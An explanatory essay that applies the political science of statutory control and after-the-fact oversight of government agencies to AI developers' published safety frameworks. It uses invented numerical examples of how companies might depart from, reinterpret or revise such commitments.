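# Statutory control and after-the-fact oversight of AI developers' safety commitments

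## Control in advance, oversight afterwards, and what AI developers have promised

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents promising to hold a model back under certain conditions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such documents. The UK government announced that, in the most extreme circumstances, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set beforehand. Suppose one of these companies tests a finished model and finds that its risks exceed the company's own threshold, while a competitor is about to release something similar. The company could hold the model back, as promised. But what could stop it from releasing the model anyway, interpreting the threshold more leniently than readers had expected, or deleting the threshold from the document?

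Legislatures have long faced a similar question when they give power to government agencies, which do not always use it as legislators intended. Political scientists, most of them studying the United States Congress, distinguish two remedies. Legislators can write limits into the law before the agency acts, or they can watch what the agency does and correct it afterwards. A government that wants AI companies to keep their safety promises can try either, but a company is not an agency, and how far the theory applies to companies is an open question.

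### Principals, agents and discretion

The theory describes a relationship that also exists outside government. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it, but cannot watch everything the agent does because watching is expensive or impossible. Magazinnik's MIT lecture course, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, applies this to managers and employees as well as to Congress and the bureaucracy. (Here, an agent is a person or an organisation. Software that acts on its own is called an "AI agent".) The principal may pick a bad agent, as an insurer does when smokers are the keenest buyers of health insurance. Economists call this adverse selection. The agent may also behave badly once the deal is done, like a driver who grows reckless after buying insurance, which is called moral hazard.

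According to *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a survey of research on the American bureaucracy, delegation causes little trouble unless the agent both wants something different from the principal and knows more than the principal does. An agent who shares the principal's aims needs little watching, and a principal who sees everything can correct one who doesn't share them.

One example is the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Congress funds the agency and lets its managers decide how many doctors to hire at each hospital and in what order to book appointments. Those decisions fall within the agency's discretion, meaning the range of choices it may make without breaking a binding rule. The managers also know far more than Congress about how long patients are waiting, and they may have reasons to keep quiet about it.

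Statutory control, or ex ante control, consists of limits on structure, procedure or discretion that legislators write into law before the agency acts. For the hospitals, Congress could set a maximum wait in the statute, or require every hospital to publish its waiting times each month. After-the-fact oversight, or ex post oversight, is the monitoring, investigation, correction and punishment that follow once the agency has acted. Congress can call the managers to a hearing or cut their budget. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, it can also overturn an agency's regulation by a faster procedure than ordinary legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) counts annual funding decisions among the most effective of these tools. The name "after the fact" is slightly loose, since the manual favours a definition of oversight that includes review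 while a programme is still running. Such oversight begins when the agency starts to act, which may be years before the programme ends. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) treats both kinds as answers to the same principal-agent problem.

Legislators could in theory remove almost all of officials' discretion, but they seldom want to, because they delegate in order to use expertise they lack. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, whose model Magazinnik teaches, argue that because government cannot match private salaries, officials who care about policy will acquire expertise only if they have some freedom to shape policy. On that view, binding officials more tightly also leaves legislators with less expertise to draw on.

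### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that people who judge Congress by how often its committees look for problems in the agencies are counting only one kind of oversight, and so may conclude that Congress neglects its duty. They named this kind police-patrol oversight. Congress acts on its own initiative and "examines a sample of executive-agency activities", hoping to find violations and discourage others. Its members and staff read documents, commission studies, visit sites and hold hearings. The annual budget hearings in both houses are the standard example.

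In their other kind of oversight, the fire alarm, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of straying and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. These give outsiders access to information and the right to sue, and make it easier for them to organise. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of the veterans' hospitals. In 2014 news outlets and the department's inspector general reported long waits at some facilities and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists. Congress then investigated and passed legislation. Committees didn't have to sample appointment books to find the problem, but it was reported only after patients had died.

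McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that both kinds of oversight are available, that agencies act as agents of Congress, and that members of Congress seek credit and avoid blame because they want to be re-elected. A member with those motives will prefer alarms. Patrols use up the member's time on activities that turn out to be in order, or on violations that no voter minds. With an alarm, the people who complain do the work of finding the problem, and the member steps in where a constituent already wants help and will remember who gave it. On their account, Congress also has no reason to neglect oversight, since this form is useful to its members and takes them almost no effort. What looks like neglect can therefore be a rational choice of alarms over patrols. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, add that officials who expect a complaint may comply before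 anybody complains.

Fire-alarm oversight, however, has to be set up in advance. Outsiders must already have access to records and a place to take their complaints, and often a legislature has provided these by statute. The two kinds of control are therefore not always rivals, since much after-the-fact oversight depends on rights that legislators created beforehand.

The argument also assumes that the people who raise alarms tell the truth. McCubbins later revisited this assumption in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994), which describes three ways a legislator can learn what an agency is doing, each with a drawback. Monitoring the agency directly takes time and resources, and defeats part of the purpose of delegating. The agency's own reports come from the party with the most to hide, and informed outsiders may have agendas too.

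Their model formalizes the last difficulty by treating each policy as a point on a line from 0 to 1, with each player preferring whichever policy is closer to its own ideal point. The legislature has to choose between the existing policy and an agency's proposal, and it may not know where the proposal lies. As an invented example, suppose the legislature's ideal is 0.4 and the existing policy is 0.5. A proposal at 0.35 would be an improvement and one at 0.8 would be much worse, but if the legislature can't tell them apart, its power to reject proposals is of little use. It can spend resources to find out, which is the police patrol, or it can ask someone who knows. If that person's ideal is also 0.4, the legislature can believe the answer. If it is 0.9, the informant gains by claiming that a proposal at 0.8 is at 0.35, so the legislature should discount the advice unless the informant would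 lose something by lying.

On this account, delegation becomes abdication when a legislature can still reward or punish an agency but cannot tell which the agency has earned. *Learning from Oversight* (1994), a companion article by the same two authors, argues that this happens only under some conditions. It disagrees with both a school that assumed experts always mislead legislators and another that assumed oversight always works.

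Later research has found specific ways that alarms can mislead. Cameron and Gordon compare an agency's clients to students, who complain when a teaching assistant marks them too low but never when the mark is too high. A legislature that listens only to complaints will hear about benefits wrongly refused but not about those wrongly granted. They also report work on judges who dissent to alert a higher court. A judge with extreme views may dissent so often, and over such small deviations, that the higher court stops listening.

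### What a safety framework contains

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. California set numerical thresholds for these terms in 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the state's law, *California's SB 53*, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and has annual revenue above $500 million.

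A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Companies publish these under different titles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025.

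Most frameworks follow the same sequence. The developer names capabilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands or out of control, such as giving useful help to someone building a biological weapon or automating AI research, and describes a threshold for each. It then tests its models, ideally in a way that draws out everything they can do, to see whether any is close to a threshold. Reaching a threshold requires stronger safeguards against misuse and tighter security around the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run it. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer waits. Nine of the twelve companies state conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. All twelve provide for updating their frameworks.

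The promises vary widely in strength. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which on a plain reading commits it to very little.

These commitments were voluntary at first. No law obliged Anthropic or OpenAI to publish anything in 2023, and the Seoul pledges were also promises. Their wording leaves most of the judgement with the companies. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company whose model reaches a threshold goes ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The developer chooses the threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate", runs the test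 and decides what the result means. It can also cancel its own rules at any time, so they hardly limit its discretion. The law has since changed in some places, and large frontier developers in California must now publish a framework and comply with it.

### Departure, reinterpretation and revision

Drift happens when conduct or policy moves away from what someone originally agreed or promised. Drift from a published promise can happen in three ways, which are easiest to explain using an invented framework that contains this sentence: "We will not release a model that gives novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon until outside experts have tested our safeguards."

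Departure means acting against a commitment whose text is still in force. For example, the developer's tests show in March that its new model gives novices meaningful help. In April, it releases the model without any outside expert having seen the safeguards, while the commitment is still on its website.

In a case of reinterpretation, the text also stays the same, but the developer reads it more loosely. The tests give the same result, and the safety team concludes that help is "meaningful" only if a novice could complete every step with it, from ordering materials to finishing a weapon. The model helps with most of the steps but not all, so the company releases it and reports that it has followed its framework. How loosely a developer can read a framework depends on how it is drafted. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve published frameworks,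 found their commitments so vague that outsiders have difficulty determining whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 percent on the assessment's scale, three times the current median.

A developer can avoid breaking a commitment by revising or deleting it before release. For example, it could post a new version of its framework on Monday, in which outside testing is something it "will seek where practicable", and release the model without it on Tuesday. It would have broken no commitment in force on the day of release. Some revisions are justified, since a developer that discovers its tests were too easy ought to rewrite them. Frequent new versions are also normal, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. But a developer can use the same power to amend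 to drop a promise it finds inconvenient.

A measure that stops one kind of drift may not stop another. A fine for breaking one's own framework would apply to the April release but not to the Monday amendment. It may even encourage amendments, because a developer that expects to miss its commitment can avoid the fine by rewriting the commitment first. A compulsory notice period of, say, ninety days before any weakening takes effect would catch the amendment, but not a company that ignores its framework or has persuaded itself of a milder reading, since that company has no amendment to announce. The obvious remedies for loose readings are tighter drafting or an outside body with the authority to settle what the words mean. But tighter drafting gives a developer that can no longer stretch "meaningful" more reason to delete the word, and an exact threshold will look out of date sooner than a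 vague one.

The three also differ in how easily outsiders can detect them. Anyone can spot a revision by comparing two published versions, so journalists and campaigners can raise the alarm with little effort, although the developer may not have broken any rule. A departure is a clear breach to anyone who knows the March test results, but perhaps only the developer's own staff know them. Reinterpretation is the hardest to detect, because an outsider needs both the test results and the company's reasoning for deciding that they did not count.

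## Why legislatures fix agency procedures instead of correcting decisions later

Even when a legislature knows exactly how an agency has drifted, it still needs enough votes to reverse the decision, and some politicians who supported the original law may by then prefer what the agency did. In 1987 McCubbins, Noll and Weingast proposed that politicians control agencies partly through the procedures they require agencies to follow. Two years later they explained that politicians cannot rely on correcting agency decisions afterwards because those decisions are difficult to reverse.

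Legal scholars usually explain these procedures as ways to protect the people a decision affects or to improve decisions. McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast accept both explanations and add a political one. Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, a set of graduate students' notes on their 1987 article, quotes the article's hypothesis that much of administrative law serves to help elected politicians "retain control of policymaking".

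### The limits of watching and threatening

Fire alarms spare legislators much of the work of monitoring. But they work only if the agency believes politicians can punish it or undo its decision, as McCubbins, Noll and Weingast point out in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989).

In principle, Congress can punish an agency by holding hearings, cutting its budget, forbidding it to spend money on a particular policy, or abolishing it. *The Political Economy of Law*, a later survey by the same three authors under their shared pen name, McNollgast, argues that such threats influence agencies even when Congress rarely carries them out, because officials anticipate them. But most of the serious punishments require a new law, which needs majorities in both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Congress once had a quicker tool, the legislative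 veto, which let both chambers (sometimes only one) cancel an agency's proposal, but the Supreme Court struck it down in *Chadha* (1983). The faster procedure that Congress created in 1996 for overturning regulations still needs the president's signature or an override.

Punishment can also hurt the people a programme is meant to help. If Congress cut the budget of the veterans' hospitals because managers had hidden long waits, the waits would probably get longer. Managers who expect Congress to foresee this have less reason to fear a cut.

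The president is in a stronger position than Congress because he or she can dismiss the heads of executive agencies and give them orders without the approval of either chamber. McCubbins and colleagues therefore expect Congress to care more about procedures than the president does. Procedures limit both the agency and what a president can get it to do.

### How an agency's decision splits the coalition

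McCubbins and colleagues argue that Congress might be unable to restore its original bargain even if monitoring cost nothing and it could see every decision. They show this with an imaginary legislature of three members, labelled 1, 2 and C, who are deciding on air pollution policy. Each possible policy is a point on a two-dimensional diagram, where one axis is how strict the limits are and the other is how far they favour established factories over new ones. Each member has a favourite point and likes a policy less the farther it lies from there. Member C acts as a one-person committee and is the only member who may propose a bill. The others cannot amend it, and all three then vote between the bill and the existing policy.

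C looks for the bill closest to C's own favourite point that at least one other member will support. C first makes a deal with member 1, and the two of them pass a bill. The agency then carries out a different policy, which becomes the new status quo, meaning the policy that stays in force if the legislature does nothing.

In the next session C cannot restore the original bargain by proposing the old bill again, because both other members now prefer the agency's policy. C's best option is a different bill that wins member 2's vote. Member 2 gains, while C and member 1, who made the original bargain, end up worse off than they were under it, even though the agency's decision had at first moved policy in member 1's favour. Nobody's preferences have changed, and everybody knows what the agency did. The outcome differs because members choose between a bill and the policy that will stand if it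 fails, and the agency has changed that policy.

### A worked example with three vetoes

The argument also applies to the House, the Senate and the president, each treated as a single player with a veto. In an invented example, existing law requires fourteen safety inspections a year at every chemical plant, and the players disagree only about that number. One chamber of Congress would prefer 2, the other 6, and the president 9. They agree on a new law that aims at 5 but leaves the exact number to an agency, because plants differ. Again, each player likes a number less the farther it is from their favourite.

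If the agency settles on 7, the chamber that wants 2 would like to go back to 5. The president won't sign a bill to do that, because her favourite number is 9 and 7 is closer to it. She would reject any number below 7, and both chambers would reject any number above it, so 7 stays.

If the agency chooses 11, the president and both chambers want a lower number. The president will accept anything from 7 upwards, because 7 is as close to her preferred 9 as 11 is. The chambers would welcome any reduction. All three prefer 9 to anything higher, so the new number will be between 7 and 9, depending on how they bargain. If the chambers can convince the president that they will send no second bill after a veto, they can insist on 7. If she can count on a better offer after a veto, she may get 9. They cannot agree on 5, because the president prefers 11 to 5.

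| Number the agency chooses | Numbers all three could agree on instead | Can they return to 5? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 4 | No |
| 3 | None | No |
| 7 | None | No |
| 11 | 7 to 9 | No |
| 14 | 4 to 9 | Yes |

In the bottom row, the agency returns to the policy that the law replaced. The original bargain is available again only if the agency chooses 13 or more, an exception that McCubbins and colleagues also note in their version. An agency that understands the arithmetic and wants as many inspections as it can get would choose 9 instead of 11, because the president will protect it there. McNollgast explain that an agency needs to satisfy only one of the players who can block a bill.

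These results depend on the strong assumptions that the players meet only once and that each knows what the others want. Without that knowledge, the agency might misjudge how far the president would protect it, or the chambers might waste effort on bills she was bound to veto. The example also leaves out veto overrides, as the paper does. If both chambers had two-thirds majorities, they could bring the agency's 7 down to somewhere between 5 and 6 without her consent.

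Repeated play matters most. According to a footnote in the paper, its conclusion holds without qualification only for a single encounter, and more complicated patterns can arise when the same parties keep dealing with one another. A president who keeps inspections at 7 this year may next year face an agency that has cut them to 3, and will then need help from the chamber that wants 2. She might therefore agree to restore 5 now, expecting the chamber to return the favour. The agency must also return for its budget every year. But such an understanding works only if both sides expect to stay in office long enough to benefit, and a president near the end of her second term does not. Politicians may sometimes recover their bargain this way, but they can't count on it when they write the law.

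### Why all sides might accept limits in advance

The president gains if the agency moves to 7, but she may still sign a law that makes such a move harder because she may not know, when she signs, which way the agency will go. Suppose 3 and 7 are equally likely. On average, the president would then be four inspections away from her preferred number and the chamber that wants 2 would be three away, the same distances as at 5. The chamber that wants 6 would be two away on average, instead of one. If the president and the chamber that wants 2 dislike risk even slightly, all three will prefer a certain 5.

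This reasoning is weaker for a president who expects to appoint the agency's head and so can predict which way it will lean. McCubbins and colleagues give further reasons that don't depend on an even gamble. Without limits on the agency, each player would lobby it, and much of their effort would cancel out. The agency could also play them off against one another by choosing whom to favour. *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (McNollgast, 1999) adds that voters and businesses make long-term commitments that depend on the law. A company building a plant to last thirty years wants some idea of the rules it will face, and it will press its representatives for protection against later changes.

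The most direct protection is to write the number 5 into the statute. McCubbins and colleagues consider this the best solution when politicians can say precisely what they want. Often they can't, because the right answer depends on technical knowledge that nobody has yet or that keeps changing. They can still decide whom the agency must hear, what it must prove and who can stop it.

### How the procedural devices work

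Notice requirements make an agency announce that it is considering a change and invite comments before it decides. The agency then cannot surprise Congress with a finished policy that already has supporters. In the inspection example, plant owners would learn of the proposal while 5 was still in force and could complain to their representatives in time.

Even with notice, though, the president can still veto a correction, and she has every reason to do so once she knows that the agency is heading for 7. McCubbins and colleagues answer that politicians can agree to block all changes before anyone knows which ones are coming. One method is to add clauses called riders to a large spending bill, forbidding agencies to spend money on particular cases or investigations. A politician may give up a change she would have liked because the same bill stops several she would have hated.

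Evidence requirements work more slowly. An agency may have to collect data, answer objections and show how its decision follows from the record. This takes staff and money, and McNollgast point out that an agency may abandon a change it could have defended in court because the defence would cost too much.

A court can also annul a decision that the record doesn't support, so the legislature has delegated correction as well as monitoring. Annulment helps with the status-quo problem because it restores the old policy without a new law. If a court finds that the agency ignored important evidence when it chose 7, the number returns to 5, and the president has no bill to veto.

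Rules about evidence also affect who has influence. If an agency must support every decision with detailed cost figures that only plant owners have, it will depend on those owners. It will depend on them less if it has its own research budget and courts review its decisions leniently. Congress can also give an agency money to help poorly organised groups take part.

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. McCubbins and colleagues compared drugs with industrial chemicals under the American law of the time. A manufacturer had to prove a drug safe before selling it, whereas regulators had to prove a chemical dangerous before keeping it off the market. If the evidence was equally uncertain for both, only the chemical could be sold. By assigning the burden of proof, legislators decide many future cases without knowing what they will be.

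Legislatures can also add veto points, stages at which somebody can block a proposal. In the 1970s the law required carmakers to give warranties on pollution-control equipment for five years or 50,000 miles. Independent garages feared that owners would go only to authorised dealers while the warranty lasted. In 1976 the House proposed a minimum of eighteen months or 18,000 miles, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could extend only if the Federal Trade Commission agreed. The Commission had already warned that the warranties could harm competition, so its veto would very probably have kept them short without any member of Congress having to follow the matter. The Senate wanted the longer period and no veto. In 1977 the two chambers settled on two years or 24,000 miles, without the veto.

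Standing is the right to take part in an agency's proceedings or challenge the result. McNollgast use a simple model to show the benefits and limits of this right. Suppose a group wants exactly 5 inspections and can have the agency's number overturned and 5 restored, but bringing the challenge is as much of a burden to the group as one inspection too many. The agency can safely set the number at 6, because the group would gain nothing overall by challenging it. At 7 the group would sue. If the agency judges this correctly, it will stop at 6 and nobody will file a case. Congress gets most of what it wanted without monitoring the agency, but it doesn't learn about the extra inspection.

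Politicians can also learn about groups from what they spend to take part. A group that pays for lawyers and expert witnesses probably cares a good deal about the outcome and has resources it could use against them at the next election. Groups that stay away are less of an electoral threat, even if the decision harms them. On this theory, procedures that work well for politicians may do little for people who are numerous but unorganised, which is a concern for anyone who wants agencies to serve the public.

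Congress usually combines several procedural devices. According to McCubbins and colleagues, it does this to put the agency under the same pressures that legislators faced when they passed the law. If manufacturers, unions and state governments all shaped the bill, each should have some way to influence the agency's decisions, and the groups that the winning coalition favoured should have better ways than the rest. Politicians don't need to know what the agency will have to decide in ten years, only whose views should count. McCubbins and colleagues compare the arrangement to an autopilot, because when the favoured groups want something different, the agency's decisions will tend to follow them without Congress passing another law.

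Fixing procedures in law can also protect a policy after its supporters lose power. McNollgast use this idea to explain the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which set basic rules for how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Congress had been debating such rules for a decade. Democrats who supported the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's economic programme of the 1930s, had resisted tight procedures while he was president and his appointees ran the agencies. Roosevelt vetoed an earlier measure, the Walter–Logan bill. After his death in 1945, these Democrats expected to lose the presidency and feared coalitional drift, a change in what the principal wants because a new majority has replaced the one that passed the law. Thirteen years of Democratic presidents had also made the courts friendlier to New Deal policies. New Deal Democrats therefore now had reason to support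 procedures that slowed change and gave judges more power.

This account explains the timing better than the usual one, in which Congress merely codified what courts already required. Direct evidence is limited because Congress passed the act without a recorded vote, so McNollgast tested their explanation on the votes for the Walter–Logan bill instead.

### The Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1977

The main case study is the Clean Air Act, which began with few procedural controls. In 1970 Congress gave the new EPA the power to set national air quality standards and let it make rules through an informal process that left it considerable freedom. The agency soon decided that regions with very clean air could allow some deterioration as long as they still met the national standards.

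The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, challenged this decision. In 1972 a federal district court ruled that the EPA had to reject state plans that failed to prevent significant deterioration of clean air, and the agency issued rules to that effect in 1974. McCubbins and colleagues argue that Congress had not intended this policy in 1970, and that a court had therefore changed the status quo without anyone in Congress choosing the change. Because judges can upset a legislative bargain as well as enforce it, legislators who rely on judicial review also take a risk on how judges will rule.

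The Nixon administration proposed an amendment to remove the requirement. Congress debated it until 1977, then enacted rules that differed little in substance from those of 1974. One explanation is that the House liked the new policy. Strict rules for clean regions discouraged industry from leaving the old manufacturing areas of the Northeast and Midwest, and so protected established factories. Because the House was content, the Senate and the president could not restore the old policy.

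That explanation depends on what each of them wanted, and the evidence for this is partly where committee members came from. In 1977, twenty-two of the forty-three members of the responsible House committee represented the industrial Northeast and Midwest, while nine of the fifteen on its Senate counterpart came from largely rural states. The House bill's rules for clean regions were generally stricter than the Senate's, which fits this pattern. But in 1976 the Senate voted 63 to 31 against an amendment that would have dropped its bill's provisions on deteriorating air quality until a commission had studied them. Many senators may have come to support the policy, in which case it didn't need a veto to survive. The vote doesn't settle this either, because the EPA's existing rules would have remained in force during the study.

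The 1977 amendments changed the EPA's procedures a great deal, and the two chambers disagreed about them along similar lines. The House wanted the EPA to support its rules with "substantial evidence", a stricter standard in court than before. It also wanted cross-examination at hearings and the power for a single chamber to cancel a rule. Demanding procedures tend to favour established companies, which have the data and can afford lawyers for long proceedings. Future factory owners seldom take part to defend their interests. The Senate had proposed none of these changes. In the final bill, the two chambers dropped the new standard of evidence and the one-chamber veto, and replaced cross-examination with written rebuttals. The Senate also kept a simple process for the EPA's review of state plans, which contained most of the rules for existing factories.

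The remaining procedure was still much more elaborate than that of 1970. The current version, in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the EPA to open a public file, or docket, for each proposed rule it covers. The agency must publish the data behind the proposal, its methods and its main legal and policy reasons. If the proposal differs significantly from the advice of the National Academy of Sciences or the EPA's own scientific review committee, the agency must explain why. Anyone may send written comments, and interested people can also speak in person. The record then stays open for thirty days for replies. The EPA must answer each significant comment when it issues the final rule, and it may not base the rule on information missing from the docket.

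One provision makes the president's influence on a rule easier to see. Before the EPA issues a rule, it sends drafts to the Office of Management and Budget, which works for the president, and other agencies comment on them. The EPA must put the drafts, the comments and its replies in the docket, where a member of Congress who suspects the White House of weakening the rule can compare the versions. However, the statute excludes these documents from the record that courts use to review the rule, so the provision does not by itself make such pressure a reason for annulment.

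The amendments also created a National Commission on Air Quality to study the policy. Its eleven members included four senior members of the two responsible committees, and no more than a third of the commission could have an interest in a business regulated by the act. Such a body gives selected groups a voice and gives Congress a source of information outside the agency. While debating the law, legislators fought over which questions the commission should study, and some tried to use the study to delay the rules on clean regions.

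Opponents of the EPA still use the procedures. Early in 2026 the agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. PBS's *Groups sue Trump's EPA over repeal of rule that supported climate protections* reports that the finding was the legal basis for nearly all climate regulation under the Clean Air Act. On 18 February a coalition of health, environmental and social justice groups asked a federal appeals court to review the repeal (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*). In April, environmental and health groups and the attorneys general of 24 states petitioned the EPA to reconsider, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. They argued that the agency had relied on technical analyses it did after the comment period closed, so nobody had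 been able to respond to them.

The procedures did not prevent the repeal, but they required the EPA to publish its reasoning and gave opponents of the repeal grounds to challenge it without having to win an argument about climate policy. A president who supports the repeal could veto a bill restoring the 2009 finding, but if the court annulled the repeal, the finding would return without a bill.

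## What procedural control costs and how well it works on agencies

The procedures that help opponents challenge the EPA's repeal also slow the agency down when it wants to tighten a standard or correct one that new research has made outdated. They can also make decisions worse if officials focus on satisfying the groups Congress chose instead of finding out what a rule would do. Whether legislators should accept these drawbacks depends on what they are most unsure about and on whether the procedures give them the control they expect.

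### Control against expertise

Bawn (1995) argues in *Political Control Versus Expertise* that legislators want an agency to make technically sound decisions and to balance competing interests as they intended, but procedures that help with one aim tend to interfere with the other. For example, a chemical plant regulator with its own laboratory and the freedom to act on the results will learn a great deal about the plants, but its staff may use that freedom to pursue their own aims. If it must instead rely on what manufacturers and unions submit, it will behave more predictably but learn less.

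In Bawn's model, legislators don't know what effects a policy will have. They also don't know what policy the agency will want, because that depends on whom its officials listen to. Wikisum's *Political control versus expertise*, another set of graduate students' notes, describes the agency's preferred policy as a draw from a range of possible positions. Legislators use procedures to set the middle of that range, by deciding whose evidence counts for most, and its width, by deciding how independent the agency will be. Greater independence widens the range, which makes the agency harder to predict, but it also lets officials use more of what they know, which makes the effects of policy easier to predict.

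Suppose legislators want the agency to inspect the chemical plants as many times as they would choose with full knowledge of the plants. The agency may miss that number because its officials want more or fewer inspections than the legislators do (a political error), or because they misjudge the danger (a technical error). Suppose also that each error is as likely to be too high as too low, that the two are unrelated, and that the loss is the square of the miss, so missing by 4 inspections is four times as bad as missing by 2. The expected loss is then the typical political error squared plus the typical technical error squared, where "typical error" means the standard deviation.

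| Agency's independence | Typical political error | Typical technical error | Expected loss | Loss if technical errors double | Loss if political errors double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 3 | 10 | 37 | 13 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| High | 3 | 1 | 10 | 13 | 37 |

Medium independence has the lowest expected loss, 8. If the plants use a new process that nobody understands well, so that technical errors double, legislators should give the agency high independence. If legislators understand the plants but distrust the officials, so that political errors double, they should give the agency little independence. The table assumes that the middle of the agency's range matches what legislators want. If the middle were 2 inspections too high, every loss would rise by 4, and legislators could remove the extra loss by changing whom the agency has to hear.

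Technical errors seem likely to be large in frontier AI, where even developers are still learning how to test their own models. But a company's aims may be further from a legislature's than an agency's are, which argues for giving companies less freedom.

In Bawn's model, independence brings knowledge. But officials also have to think the knowledge is worth acquiring, and Stephenson (2007) examines how this depends on the enactment cost, which is what an agency must spend to adopt a rule. For example, an agency might value a rule at +10 if it works and −6 if it doesn't, with even odds. Without further study, the agency would adopt the rule for an average gain of 2. A study that settled the question would let it drop a bad rule, which is worth 3 on average. If procedures add an enactment cost of 2, adopting the rule without the study brings an average gain of zero, and the study is worth 4.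 If the enactment cost is 5, the agency will adopt the rule only if it knows the rule will work. It then gains 5 half the time, so the study is worth 2.5.

These numbers are also invented, but they are consistent with Stephenson's result. Making a rule harder to adopt increases expertise if an uninformed agency would adopt the rule anyway, and reduces it if an uninformed agency would keep the status quo. Tighter control therefore doesn't always reduce expertise. A moderate burden may lead officials to study a rule they would otherwise have rushed out, while a heavy one gives them little reason to study it.

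### Oversight as a partial substitute

The table leaves out any chance to correct the agency later. Bawn's *Choosing Strategies to Control the Bureaucracy* (1997) considers later correction from the position of an individual legislator. She argues that statutory control and oversight can partly replace each other. The mix a legislator prefers depends on the policy area and on whether the legislator sits on the committee that oversees the agency.

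Two legislators who want the same policy can disagree about procedure if only one of them sits on the committee that oversees the agency. Committee members can call the head of the agency to a hearing, question its budget and press its staff in private. Suppose this lets a member halve the political errors in the table. The member's expected losses fall to 9.25 with low independence, 5 with medium and 3.25 with high, so the member will want a highly independent agency. A legislator outside the committee still faces losses of 10, 8 and 10, and prefers medium independence. If the committee pulls the agency towards views the outsider doesn't share, the political errors grow from the outsider's point of view, and strict limits in the statute may look best.

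Some evidence suggests that legislators rely less on statutory control when they can oversee an agency after the fact. Gersen reports Bawn's finding that members of oversight committees were less likely to seek statutory limits on an agency's discretion. He also cites work by Huber and Shipan (2002) on US states, where legislatures that could use a veto or similar tools after the fact seemed to write less detailed statutes.

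How well oversight works depends on the policy area, because legislators must be able to judge an agency's results. A hospital's waiting times are available within weeks, but harm from a chemical may take decades to appear. Quick results can also mislead. Gersen gives the example of a rule requiring carmakers to install automatic seat belts, which may save few lives if drivers can easily disconnect them or drive more aggressively because they feel safer. A legislature that punished the agency for every disappointing result would sometimes punish a sensible decision. Legislators who lacked the expertise to write the policy may also be unable to tell an honest mistake from neglect.

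When correcting an agency's decisions afterwards is easy and effective, limits fixed in advance needlessly keep the agency from using what it knows. Such limits become more attractive as correction gets harder or less effective. But later oversight can't fully replace them where the harm is permanent, or where the agency's decision has already split the coalition that would have to reverse it.

### How much discretion legislatures grant

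Any statutory limit leaves an agency some discretion, and legislators have to decide how much. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) compare this decision to a company's choice between making a part and buying it. Congress can write detailed policy itself, through committees that are slow and have their own interests, or delegate the work to an agency that may depart from what Congress wants. The better choice varies by issue. They studied major laws passed since the Second World War and found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when the president belonged to the other party.

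This finding fits the ally principle, according to which a principal gives more freedom to an agent that shares its aims. Legislators should also grant more discretion the less they know, compared with the agency, about how a policy will turn out. In an earlier model by Epstein and O'Halloran that also includes oversight, Congress gives considerable authority even to agencies it disagrees with, provided it can find out what they are doing and control which corrections come to a vote. Under these conditions, it gives them even more authority as future events become harder to predict.

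Later theorists have questioned how widely the ally principle holds. Gersen describes a model by Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) in which officials must spend resources to become experts, and those whose views differ from the politicians' are more likely to do so. Under some levels of uncertainty, politicians then do better to delegate to an agency that isn't an ally. In Gailmard's (2002) model, legislators can also spend resources to get information. They have the most reason to do so when they disagree with the agency, and once they are better informed, they have less reason to grant discretion.

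A law may also be vague because the legislature lacked the time and staff to write detailed limits, a constraint that Huber and Shipan stress in their comparison of statutes. The agency may then have more freedom than the legislature would like. It is hard to tell from the text alone whether legislators trusted the agency or just couldn't draft anything tighter.

Some political scientists criticize models of this kind. *Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy* reviews them and argues that technical questions have come to dominate the field and that its standard approach has been limiting and in some respects misleading. Many of the early models simplified by holding politicians' preferences fixed, although elections change them.

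### Limits that bind later majorities

Horn and Shepsle (1989), commenting on the article by McCubbins and colleagues, pointed out that the legislature supervising an agency may have a different majority from the one that created it. Shepsle (1992) developed the idea and named the danger coalitional drift. Legislators who want their policy to last must guard against both the agency and their own successors, and a measure that reduces one risk can increase the other.

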